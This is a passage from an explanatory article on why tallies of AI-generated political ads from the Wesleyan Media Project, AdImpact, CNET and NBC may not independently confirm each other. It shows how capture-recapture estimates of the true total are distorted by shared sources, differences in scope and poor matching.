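Two press reports that October gave different totals from the project. Rogelberg reported $137 million on October 21. Three days later, Dale Leal reported Ridout's estimate that the list had passed 200 ads and $100 million about a month after the September count. The lower figure in the later article could be misread as a disagreement between two organizations or a drop in the total. The dates probably explain only part of the difference, because a $37 million gap would take more than three weeks to build up at $1.5 million a day. Ridout was probably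 also giving a cautious round number.

### Would agreement between the tallies confirm them?

If AdImpact had also counted 220 AI ads by October 11, that would be only weak evidence that 220 was right, because a report from AdImpact is enough to put an ad on the Wesleyan list. A mistake in such a report could appear in both tallies, and an AI ad that AdImpact didn't recognize would also be missing from Wesleyan's list unless the project learned about it some other way.

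The Wesleyan Media Project can add AdImpact's finds to its own, so an AdImpact tally that used the same rules and covered the same dates should not be much larger than Wesleyan's. If it were, AdImpact might not have told the project about every ad it flagged, or the project might have rejected some of them. A smaller AdImpact tally would be less surprising, since the project also uses disclaimers, news reports and its own coders.

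Matching dollar totals would be even weaker evidence of accuracy, since both would come from AdImpact's estimates. If AdImpact estimated the airtime for an ad at $1 million when the sponsor paid $800,000, both tallies would be $200,000 too high and would still match. A better check would be to compare AdImpact's estimates with records from another source, such as the spending reports that outside groups file with the Federal Election Commission.

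CNET is a separate organization, but its reporting could also add ads to the Wesleyan list, because the project accepts news reports as evidence. Overlap between the two lists may therefore not be independent confirmation. For example, if CNET published a story identifying 30 unlabeled AI ads, the project's staff could find 25 of them in AdImpact's data and add them. The project's list would then include 83 percent of CNET's ads, even though the staff might not have found any of the 25 without the story.

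A reporter starting a tally might, in turn, begin with the Wesleyan releases or call one of the directors for examples. There is no evidence that CNET did this, but it can't be ruled out without a description of CNET's method. NBC's count raises a similar problem, since Wesleyan could have added any ad described in NBC's March story to its list in May because of that story.

Comparing the tallies could still expose simple errors, such as an ad counted twice or assigned to the wrong sponsor in one of them.

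### How two lists could estimate the total

The method that biologists use to count animals would also work with lists from two organizations, if each had searched separately. The formula is:

N = n1 × n2 / m

N is the estimated total number of AI ads, n1 and n2 are the numbers of ads on the two lists, and m is the number on both. Suppose the first list has 220 ads, the second has 100, and they share 70. Then N = 220 × 100 / 70, or about 314.

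The first list includes 70 percent of the ads on the second, and the formula assumes that it includes the same share of all AI ads. The two lists together contain 250 different ads, so the formula implies that there are about 64 more that neither organization found.

With lists of this size, the usual margin of error would give a range of about 280 to 350 ads. But this range accounts only for chance, and it assumes that being on one list didn't make an ad more likely to be on the other.

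That assumption fails when the lists share sources. Suppose there are really 600 AI ads. The first list's 220 are about 37 percent of them, so an independently compiled list of 100 should share about 37 ads with the first, and the formula would give about 600. But if both organizations read the same news stories and receive the same reports from AdImpact, they might share 70 ads. The formula would again give 314, just over half the true number, and 600 would be far above the top of the margin of error.

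In the most extreme case, the second organization copies all 100 of its ads from the first list. The overlap is then 100, and the formula gives 220 × 100 / 100 = 220, so the first list would appear complete however many ads it had missed.

Differences in scope can instead make the estimate too high. Suppose 20 of the 100 ads on the second list are unpaid videos, which the first organization would never have listed. Including them makes the first list look less thorough than it was. Without them, the second list has 80 ads, and the estimate falls from 314 to about 251. Poor matching can also inflate the estimate. If the two organizations described 14 of the shared ads too differently for anyone to match them, the overlap would appear to be 56 and the estimate would rise to about 393.

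### What the organizations would have to publish

Totals aren't enough for this calculation, because finding m requires comparing the lists ad by ad. Each organization would need to publish every ad's sponsor, title, and first air date, along with either AdImpact's identification number or a link to the video. Matching ads by title alone would be risky, since a sponsor may use the same title for a 15-second and a 30-second version.

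They would also need to publish their rules and end dates. A researcher could then remove unpaid videos, ads in races that only one organization followed, and ads that came out after the earlier list closed.

The most useful addition would be a note on how each organization first learned about each ad. Researchers could then set aside the ads that either organization got from the other or from the same news story. Suppose that left 60 ads found independently by Wesleyan's coders and 40 by AdImpact's staff, with eight on both lists. The formula would give 60 × 40 / 8 = 300. That could still be too low, because both groups would miss the same subtle uses of AI. It would also be imprecise with only eight ads in common, since an overlap of six would have given an estimate of 400.

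A third list would help if its makers had searched for ads themselves. Researchers could then check whether two of the lists overlapped more than their overlaps with the third would suggest, and adjust for some of the dependence between them. They couldn't adjust for a source that all three had used, such as a widely read news story about a deepfake.
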